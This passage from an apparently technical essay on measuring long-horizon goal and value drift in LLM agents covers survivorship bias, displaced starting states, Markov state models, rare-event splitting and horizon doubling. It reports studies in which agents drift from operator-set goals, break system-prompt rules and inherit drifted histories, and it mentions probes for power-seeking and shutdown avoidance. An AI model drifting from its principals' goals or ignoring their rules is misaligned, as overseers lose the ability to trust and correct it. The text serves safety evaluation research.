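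Deaths also change which agents appear later in the record. Mire, a ruthless character with no moral boundaries at the start, survived four of the nine runs. Only about 5% of the helpful characters survived, and most of them had started with two boundaries. The average number of boundaries among living agents would therefore fall as the helpful ones died, even if no agent had edited its profile.

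Ng and colleagues avoid this by keeping the last profile of each dead agent, but then the dead count as unchanged for the rest of the run. Suppose every living agent has a 1% chance per tick of revising its profile, and half the agents die at tick 20. After 300 ticks, 95% of the survivors will have revised their profile at least once, but only 18% of the dead will have. The combined figure of 57% greatly understates how many agents would change if all of them lived for 300 ticks. A rate per tick lived corrects for this, provided the agents most likely to change are not also the most likely to die.

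Deployed agents can disappear from the record too, because operators shut down or reset agents that behave strangely. The agents still running after a year would then be an unusually stable group. A researcher who studied only these would underestimate how much a new agent is likely to drift.

### Reverting an edited self-description

An operator who finds an unwanted change in an agent's self-description can restore the old text. Tallam tested whether this also restores the old behaviour. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that called for caution and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and the agent stored memories of a user who repeatedly asked for speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

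Another model rated the answers to five workplace problems on a scale from 1 (cautious) to 7 (decisive). The average was 2.0 before the edit, 7.0 with the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the original description clearly did not bring back the original behaviour. But the memories contained explicit requests for speed, so the agent may simply have been following the user's wishes. Tallam did not test an agent that had collected the same memories under the original description, so we cannot tell whether the edit had any lasting effect of its own.

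On 18 April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, collecting 240 responses across ten tasks, three random seeds and four conditions. This time a program measured how much each response differed in meaning from the original agent's response to the same task. After the original description returned, an average of 78% of the change remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

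These high figures are weak evidence that the edited values persisted. The memory was 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, so the edited agent had written none of it. Adding 50 brief answers to a prompt might make any agent write more briefly. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate lasting effects of the memory from a general sensitivity to extra text, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory.

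Even if the first figure of 0.68 is right, regular corrections could still keep drift within limits. Suppose that an agent's values follow a random walk with one step a night, and that an operator restores the self-description every week but leaves 68% of the deviation in place. Just before each correction, the typical deviation settles at

s · √(7 / (1 − 0.68²)) = 3.6 s

With perfect corrections the deviation would be 2.6 s, and without any it would reach 19 s after a year. The calculation assumes that corrections work as well in the twelfth month as in the first. Tallam argues that corrections become less effective the longer they are delayed, because the edited description shapes memories that outlast it. If so, the deviation would be larger for an operator who corrected the agent only occasionally.

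### Errors in both directions

The case that short tests miss important failures rests on real use as well as small experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it developed new tests and safeguards. OpenAI now argues that evaluations should reflect "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment".

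This shows that short tests can miss failures, but not that the model's values drifted. Even if the chance of failure at each step stays constant, a longer run is more likely to include a failure. The model was also more persistent than its predecessors, so some of the new behaviour may have come from the model rather than the length of the run. OpenAI also relied on human correction, which chain experiments usually leave out. Its new monitor can pause a session and ask the user to check it.

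A short chain may overstate or understate drift, depending partly on whether anchors keep their influence as an agent's memory grows. Suppose an agent has a fixed charter of 1,000 words, its notes grow by 100 words a night, and the charter's influence is proportional to its share of the total text. That share falls from 100% at the start to 17% after 50 nights and less than 3% after a year. The table compares this agent with one that has no anchor and one whose anchor keeps a constant weight of 1%. In all three cases, each step adds the same amount of random change.

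| Anchor | Spread after 50 steps | After 365 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 s | 19 s | 100 s |
| Constant weight of 1% | 5.6 s | 7.1 s | 7.1 s |
| Charter with a shrinking share | 1.8 s | 4.3 s | 22 s |

After fifty steps, the agent with the charter appears the most stable of the three. An experimenter who assumed its spread had levelled off would underestimate the spread after 10,000 steps by a factor of twelve. If she tested the same agent without its charter and extrapolated a random walk, she would overestimate that spread by a factor of more than four.

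The charter's influence may not be proportional to its share of the text. Models may give special weight to a system prompt, and software can limit how many notes an agent reads at once. Either would slow or prevent the decline. But OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which suggests that an instruction can lose influence even if nobody changes it. Training the model to remember its instructions helped it stay aligned for longer.

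## Experiments that learn more from short chains

An experimenter who can't run 10,000 steps can still choose where her chains start, which of them to copy and how to combine their records. A good choice can cut the steps she needs by a factor of twenty. But each design relies on its own assumptions, and most help with only one or two of the three patterns of drift.

### Starting far from the attractor

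The pull towards an attractor grows with distance, so it is hard to measure in a chain that starts at the attractor. Suppose λ is 0.99 and a chain starts ten step sizes away. After ten steps, the average gap is 10 × 0.99^10 = 9.04, so the chain has moved back by 0.96 step sizes on average. Individual chains scatter by about 3.1 step sizes, which is too much to detect this movement reliably in a single chain. Averaging 65 chains reduces the standard error to 3.1/√65 = 0.38. The expected return is then 2.5 standard errors, enough for an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

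The same calculation works for other designs. If the experimenter knows the attractor m and measures without noise, she needs enough data that

(1 − λ)² · Σ(x − m)² / s² ≈ 6.2

where the sum covers every step of every chain. At λ = 0.99, the squared distances, in units of s², must add up to about 62,000. A ten-step chain contributes about 43 if it starts at the attractor and about 958 if it starts ten step sizes away. A long chain that has settled contributes about 50 per step.

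| Design | Chains | Steps in each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the attractor | 1,450 | 10 | 14,500 |
| Start ten step sizes away | 65 | 10 | 650 |
| One long chain | 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, a poor approximation for one long chain that resembles a random walk. Gonzalo and Lee's simulations imply that about 1,000 steps would be enough, rather than 1,300.

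If the experimenter doesn't know the attractor, she can start half her chains high and half low, 20 step sizes apart, and check whether the gap between the two groups shrinks. This takes about 66 chains in total, only slightly more than before. It also keeps her from mistaking a steady lean in one direction for a pull toward the attractor, because a steady lean would move both groups equally and leave the gap unchanged.

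She should still report each group separately, because the pull may be stronger from one side. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on programming tasks with a rule in the system prompt. The models broke the rule more often when it conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy. An agent pushed towards carelessness about privacy might therefore recover quickly, while one pushed towards excessive caution might stay overcautious.

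Measurement noise increases the number of chains the test needs, from 66 to about 190 if each reading has an error of three step sizes. But it does not create a false pull as long as the experimenter sets the starting states herself instead of picking agents that happened to score high.

Increasing the starting displacement from ten to 20 step sizes reduces the number of chains needed from 65 to about 17, if the pull keeps growing with distance. A distant start might also put the agent near a different attractor. Finding one would be useful, but it would not show how often an agent reaches it by itself.

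### Giving an agent a drifted history

One way to displace an agent is to give it the history of another agent that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues did this in the stock-trading simulation, where the agent's goal was profit and it received messages urging environmental action. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without a reasoning mode. They ran each experiment ten times per model.

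The researchers first confirmed that these models barely drifted from a clean start. They then took one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked each model to continue it for ten more quarters. They scored drift by how much of the fund was in the wrong stocks at that moment, so a model could bring its score back to zero by selling those stocks.

Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model.

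In another experiment, GPT-4o mini first had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then switch to profit. It played ten quarters of the profit phase before another model took over for the last ten. Recovery was harder after the longer emissions phase. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift when that phase lasted 16 quarters, but only GPT-5.1 did when it lasted 32. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks.

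The models that recovered only partly might have recovered fully with more than ten steps, since a chain with λ = 0.99 would still have 90% of its deviation after ten. Agents that drifted also received messages praising their change of direction, so the displaced models had a different history from the models with a clean start and also faced different pressure. The difference in pressure may help to explain why some drifted further.

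Drift also depended on the setting. When the researchers repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift afterwards. A simpler test, in which a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, did not predict these outcomes well. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt in that test more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the worst at recovering from an inherited history.

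### Stitching short runs together

Stitching combines short runs from many starting points into a model of the whole process. The experimenter sorts the possible states into groups and counts how often the runs move from one group to another. The estimated chance of moving from group i to group j is

T(i, j) = moves from i to j / all moves from i

Raising this table of probabilities to the power k gives a forecast for k steps ahead, even if no run lasted that long.

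Chemists call the result a Markov state model and use it to study molecules that change shape too slowly to simulate directly. In *Constructing the equilibrium ensemble of folding pathways from short off-equilibrium simulations*, Noé, Schütte and colleagues (2009) studied the folding of PinWW, a small part of a protein. They ran 180 simulations of 115 nanoseconds each, 100 from nearly folded shapes and 80 from unfolded ones. No single run folded all the way. They sorted the shapes into 1,734 groups and estimated a relaxation time of 26 microseconds, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 78. The estimate was within a factor of two of the 13.2 microseconds measured in the laboratory, even though each run covered less than a hundredth of that time.

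The same method could work for an agent with two regions of behaviour, A and B. Suppose an experimenter records 5,000 steps in each region and sees five moves from A to B and 20 from B to A. The estimated chance per step is 0.001 for leaving A and 0.004 for leaving B, so the agent should spend 80% of its time in A in the long run. The persistence is 1 − 0.001 − 0.004 = 0.995, which gives a half-life of 138 steps, nearly three times the length of a fifty-step run. But with only five moves out of A, the true chance of leaving A could easily be a third of the estimate or twice the estimate.

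The forecast is also reliable only if the groups account for everything that affects the next step. Suppose the experimenter groups agents by whether they act cautiously. Half the cautious agents have a note that gives them a 10% chance per step of becoming careless for good, and the other half never change. She sees 5% of the cautious agents become careless in the first step and assumes this rate applies to every cautious agent.

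| Steps | Forecast still cautious | Actually still cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% |

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test looks for this kind of error. It compares the forecast from the short-interval table with moves counted directly over longer intervals:

T(1)^k ≈ T(k)

In *Markov models of molecular kinetics* (2011), Prinz, Wu and colleagues recommend making the comparison at every interval that has data. They warn that checking only at twice the original interval is unreliable because small errors can grow, as they do in the table above. In one of their examples, a model with two groups gave wrong forecasts when they counted moves over 100 steps and good ones when they counted over 500. With six groups, even the 100-step counts gave good forecasts.

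An experimenter with fifty-step runs can't count moves over 500 steps, so she would need finer groups and more runs to fill them. The choice of starting points also matters. *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations* (Nüske, Wu and colleagues, 2017) analysed a system with two regions in which 90% of the runs started in one of them. With short counting intervals, the standard method gave a badly wrong estimate of the time spent in each region and made the system appear to settle faster than it did. The paper derived a correction that uses moves over two successive intervals. Dividing the system into five groups instead of two removed most of the error.

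Stitching can reveal slow convergence and movement between several attractors, but only along routes that some run has taken. If no run leaves A, the model predicts that none ever will. Unlike a molecule, which can return to an earlier shape, a growing memory file may never return to an earlier text. An experimenter would therefore have to group agents by behaviour and assume that the file's age makes no difference. If the runs last fifty steps, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test can check this assumption only over fifty steps, which leaves it untested over 10,000.

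### Copying runs that approach a rare state

When a shift is very rare, simply pooling short runs can give the wrong rate. Paci, Cavalli and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis of the distributed computing approach*, tested pooling on a small peptide that folds. The pooled runs gave the right folding rate only if each lasted longer than about a hundredth of the folding time. The fastest folding events also took unusual routes. If the same ratio applied to an agent that shifts once in 10,000 steps, each run would need at least 100 steps, but we have no particular reason to expect that it does.

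Splitting can reach rare states with less computing. The experimenter defines intermediate levels on the way to the rare state, saves each run that reaches the next level, and starts several copies from there. As *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) explains, the small probability becomes a product of larger ones:

P(rare state) = P(level 1) · P(level 2, given level 1) · … · P(rare state, given the last level)

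*Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) describes a version that estimates a hazard. It multiplies the rate at which runs cross the first level by the chance that a crossing continues to the rare state. Suppose an agent's caution score is usually near 90, falls below 70 once in 50 steps, and has a one in ten chance of continuing from 70 to 50, from 50 to 30, and from 30 to 10. The hazard of reaching 10 is then

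1/50 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 50,000 per step

The experimenter could collect 1,000 crossings of the first level and start 1,000 runs at each of the three stages. If these runs average 50 steps, the experiment takes about 200,000 steps and estimates the hazard with a standard error of about 17%. Waiting for shifts in ordinary runs would take about 1.8 million steps for the same precision. The calculation assumes that the copies behave independently and that only the score affects the chance of reaching the next level.

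Splitting requires a way to restart a run from an exact copy of its state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) requires a checkpoint with everything the simulator needs to continue. For an agent, this would include its notes, current context, files and the state of its simulated mailbox. The copies must also be able to diverge. *Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events* restricts these methods to systems with random dynamics. Under greedy decoding, copies of an agent would stay identical as long as they received the same input.

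The choice of levels is harder. According to *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022), the results depend critically on the measure of progress, and the best measure is usually unknown. If an agent becomes careless because one nightly review deletes a line from its instructions, its score may drop from 90 to 10 in one step. Copying runs with a score of 50 would then not help find the shift. Because splitting can miss sudden shifts like this, it is better suited to those that build up through visible stages.

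Researchers have started to use splitting on language models, mostly to find rare outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that sets each level from the scores of the current samples, discards the samples below it and copies the rest. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished texts seem likely to end in a rare failure, and shift computing time to those texts. Their method was more efficient than ordinary sampling in safety-related tasks. An agent's notes are much more complicated than an unfinished text, but internal activity might help an experimenter find a measure of progress that a questionnaire would miss.

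*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) connects splitting with tests of whether an agent reaches the milestones of a longer task. It argues that a record without failures bounds the risk of a long series of attempts only when combined with a model of how failures affect later attempts. For a memory loop, that model would have to describe whether a failed shift leaves the notes unchanged or makes the next shift more likely.

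### Forecasting over queries instead of time

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from a small test by estimating the probability of failure instead of counting failures. A model might refuse a dangerous request every time an experimenter tries it, yet have a one in a million chance of complying. The researchers estimate this chance for each query and study how the highest chance rises as the number of queries grows.

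"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest chance of any single query producing the behaviour rises predictably with the number of queries: its negative logarithm falls roughly as a power of that number. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a chance of e^−16, or about one in nine million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of e^−8, or about one in 3,000. The negative logarithm has halved from 16 to 8 with a tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is e^−4 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and e^−2, or about one in seven, for the riskiest of 100,000. The test of 1,000 queries used to make this forecast would probably have produced no failures.

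Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In a second experiment, they varied the system prompt and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had reached a probability of 0.5.

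Jones and colleagues extrapolate over the number of queries, not over time. Each query starts a new conversation, so 90,000 queries are more like 90,000 first steps than one chain of 90,000 steps. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, whereas an agent's notes change what it reads next.

Measuring probabilities could still be useful for agents. An experimenter could take 1,000 saved memory files, run the same nightly review 100 times on each, and count how often the review removes a rule about spending money. This would give her a separate estimate of the hazard for each file, instead of a single yes or no. If the files came from agents of different ages, she could also see whether the hazard rises with age. At one minute per review, the experiment would take 69 days on one machine or about 17 hours on a hundred.

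### Doubling the horizon

All these designs produce forecasts, and the most direct test of a forecast is to run some chains longer. In horizon doubling, the experimenter fits a formula to the first n steps, writes down what it predicts for 2n and 4n steps, and only then continues the chains. If she chose the formula after seeing the longer runs, she could almost always find one that fitted.

When the chains are longer, fewer are also needed to tell a random walk from slow convergence. The table shows this for chains that start at the attractor. Its last column gives the number of chains needed for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, assuming the experimenter knows the step size s and uses only the final spread.

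| Steps | Spread, random walk | Spread, λ = 0.99 | Chains needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 s | 5.6 s | 65 |
| 100 | 10.0 s | 6.6 s | 20 |
| 200 | 14.1 s | 7.0 s | 8 |

Running eight chains for 200 steps takes 1,600 steps in total, about half as many as running 65 chains for 50 steps. An experimenter who has already run many 50-step chains could extend a few chosen at random.

The forecasts should come with ranges, and the experimenter should report every miss. If the 95% ranges are right, about one chain in twenty will fall outside them. If many chains miss on the same side and the misses grow between 2n and 4n, the formula probably doesn't hold over the long run. If most chains are close to the forecast but one or two are very far from it, those one or two may have shifted abruptly.

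Perez and colleagues made a similar check with their ten-step predictions but gave no figure for the error. Jones and colleagues reported both the size and the direction of their errors. In a test of which model could generate the more effective attacks, they also found that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

Success at 200 steps gives some reason to trust a forecast for 400, but going from 200 to 10,000 would take more than five doublings. Each doubling adds as many steps as the whole chain before it, so this design doesn't remove the need for long runs, though it can catch a bad formula early.

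### What a short study should report

A short study should report the longest half-life and the largest hazard that its data cannot rule out. A developer cannot estimate what might happen in a year from the statement "The agent was stable for fifty steps."

Suppose a study runs the 65 displaced chains and finds the expected return of 0.96 step sizes, with a standard error of 0.38. The best estimate of the half-life is 69 steps, but at the 95% confidence level the true return could be as small as 0.33, which would mean a half-life of about 210 steps. If the range for the return included zero, the study could not exclude a random walk and should report that it found no upper limit on the half-life.

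The same study covers only 650 steps. Even if no abrupt shift occurs in them, the hazard could still be as high as one in 220 per step, by the rule of three. A developer planning a year of nightly reviews can use this limit together with the upper limit on the half-life, 210 steps. With that half-life, ordinary drift would have a spread of about 12 s after a year, compared with 7 s at the best estimate. With a hazard of one in 220, the chance of at least one abrupt shift during the year would be 81%.

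Starting 1,450 chains at the attractor is a very inefficient way to measure the half-life, but the design's 14,500 steps would put an upper bound on the hazard of about one in 4,800, or at most a 7% chance of a shift in a year. A study that aims to bound both risks could start a few dozen chains far from the attractor and spend the rest of its budget on long runs from ordinary starting states. It should report its bounds with the measure it used, the range of starting states and the number of steps in each chain, because a bound on the hazard in the first ten steps may not apply to the three-hundredth.
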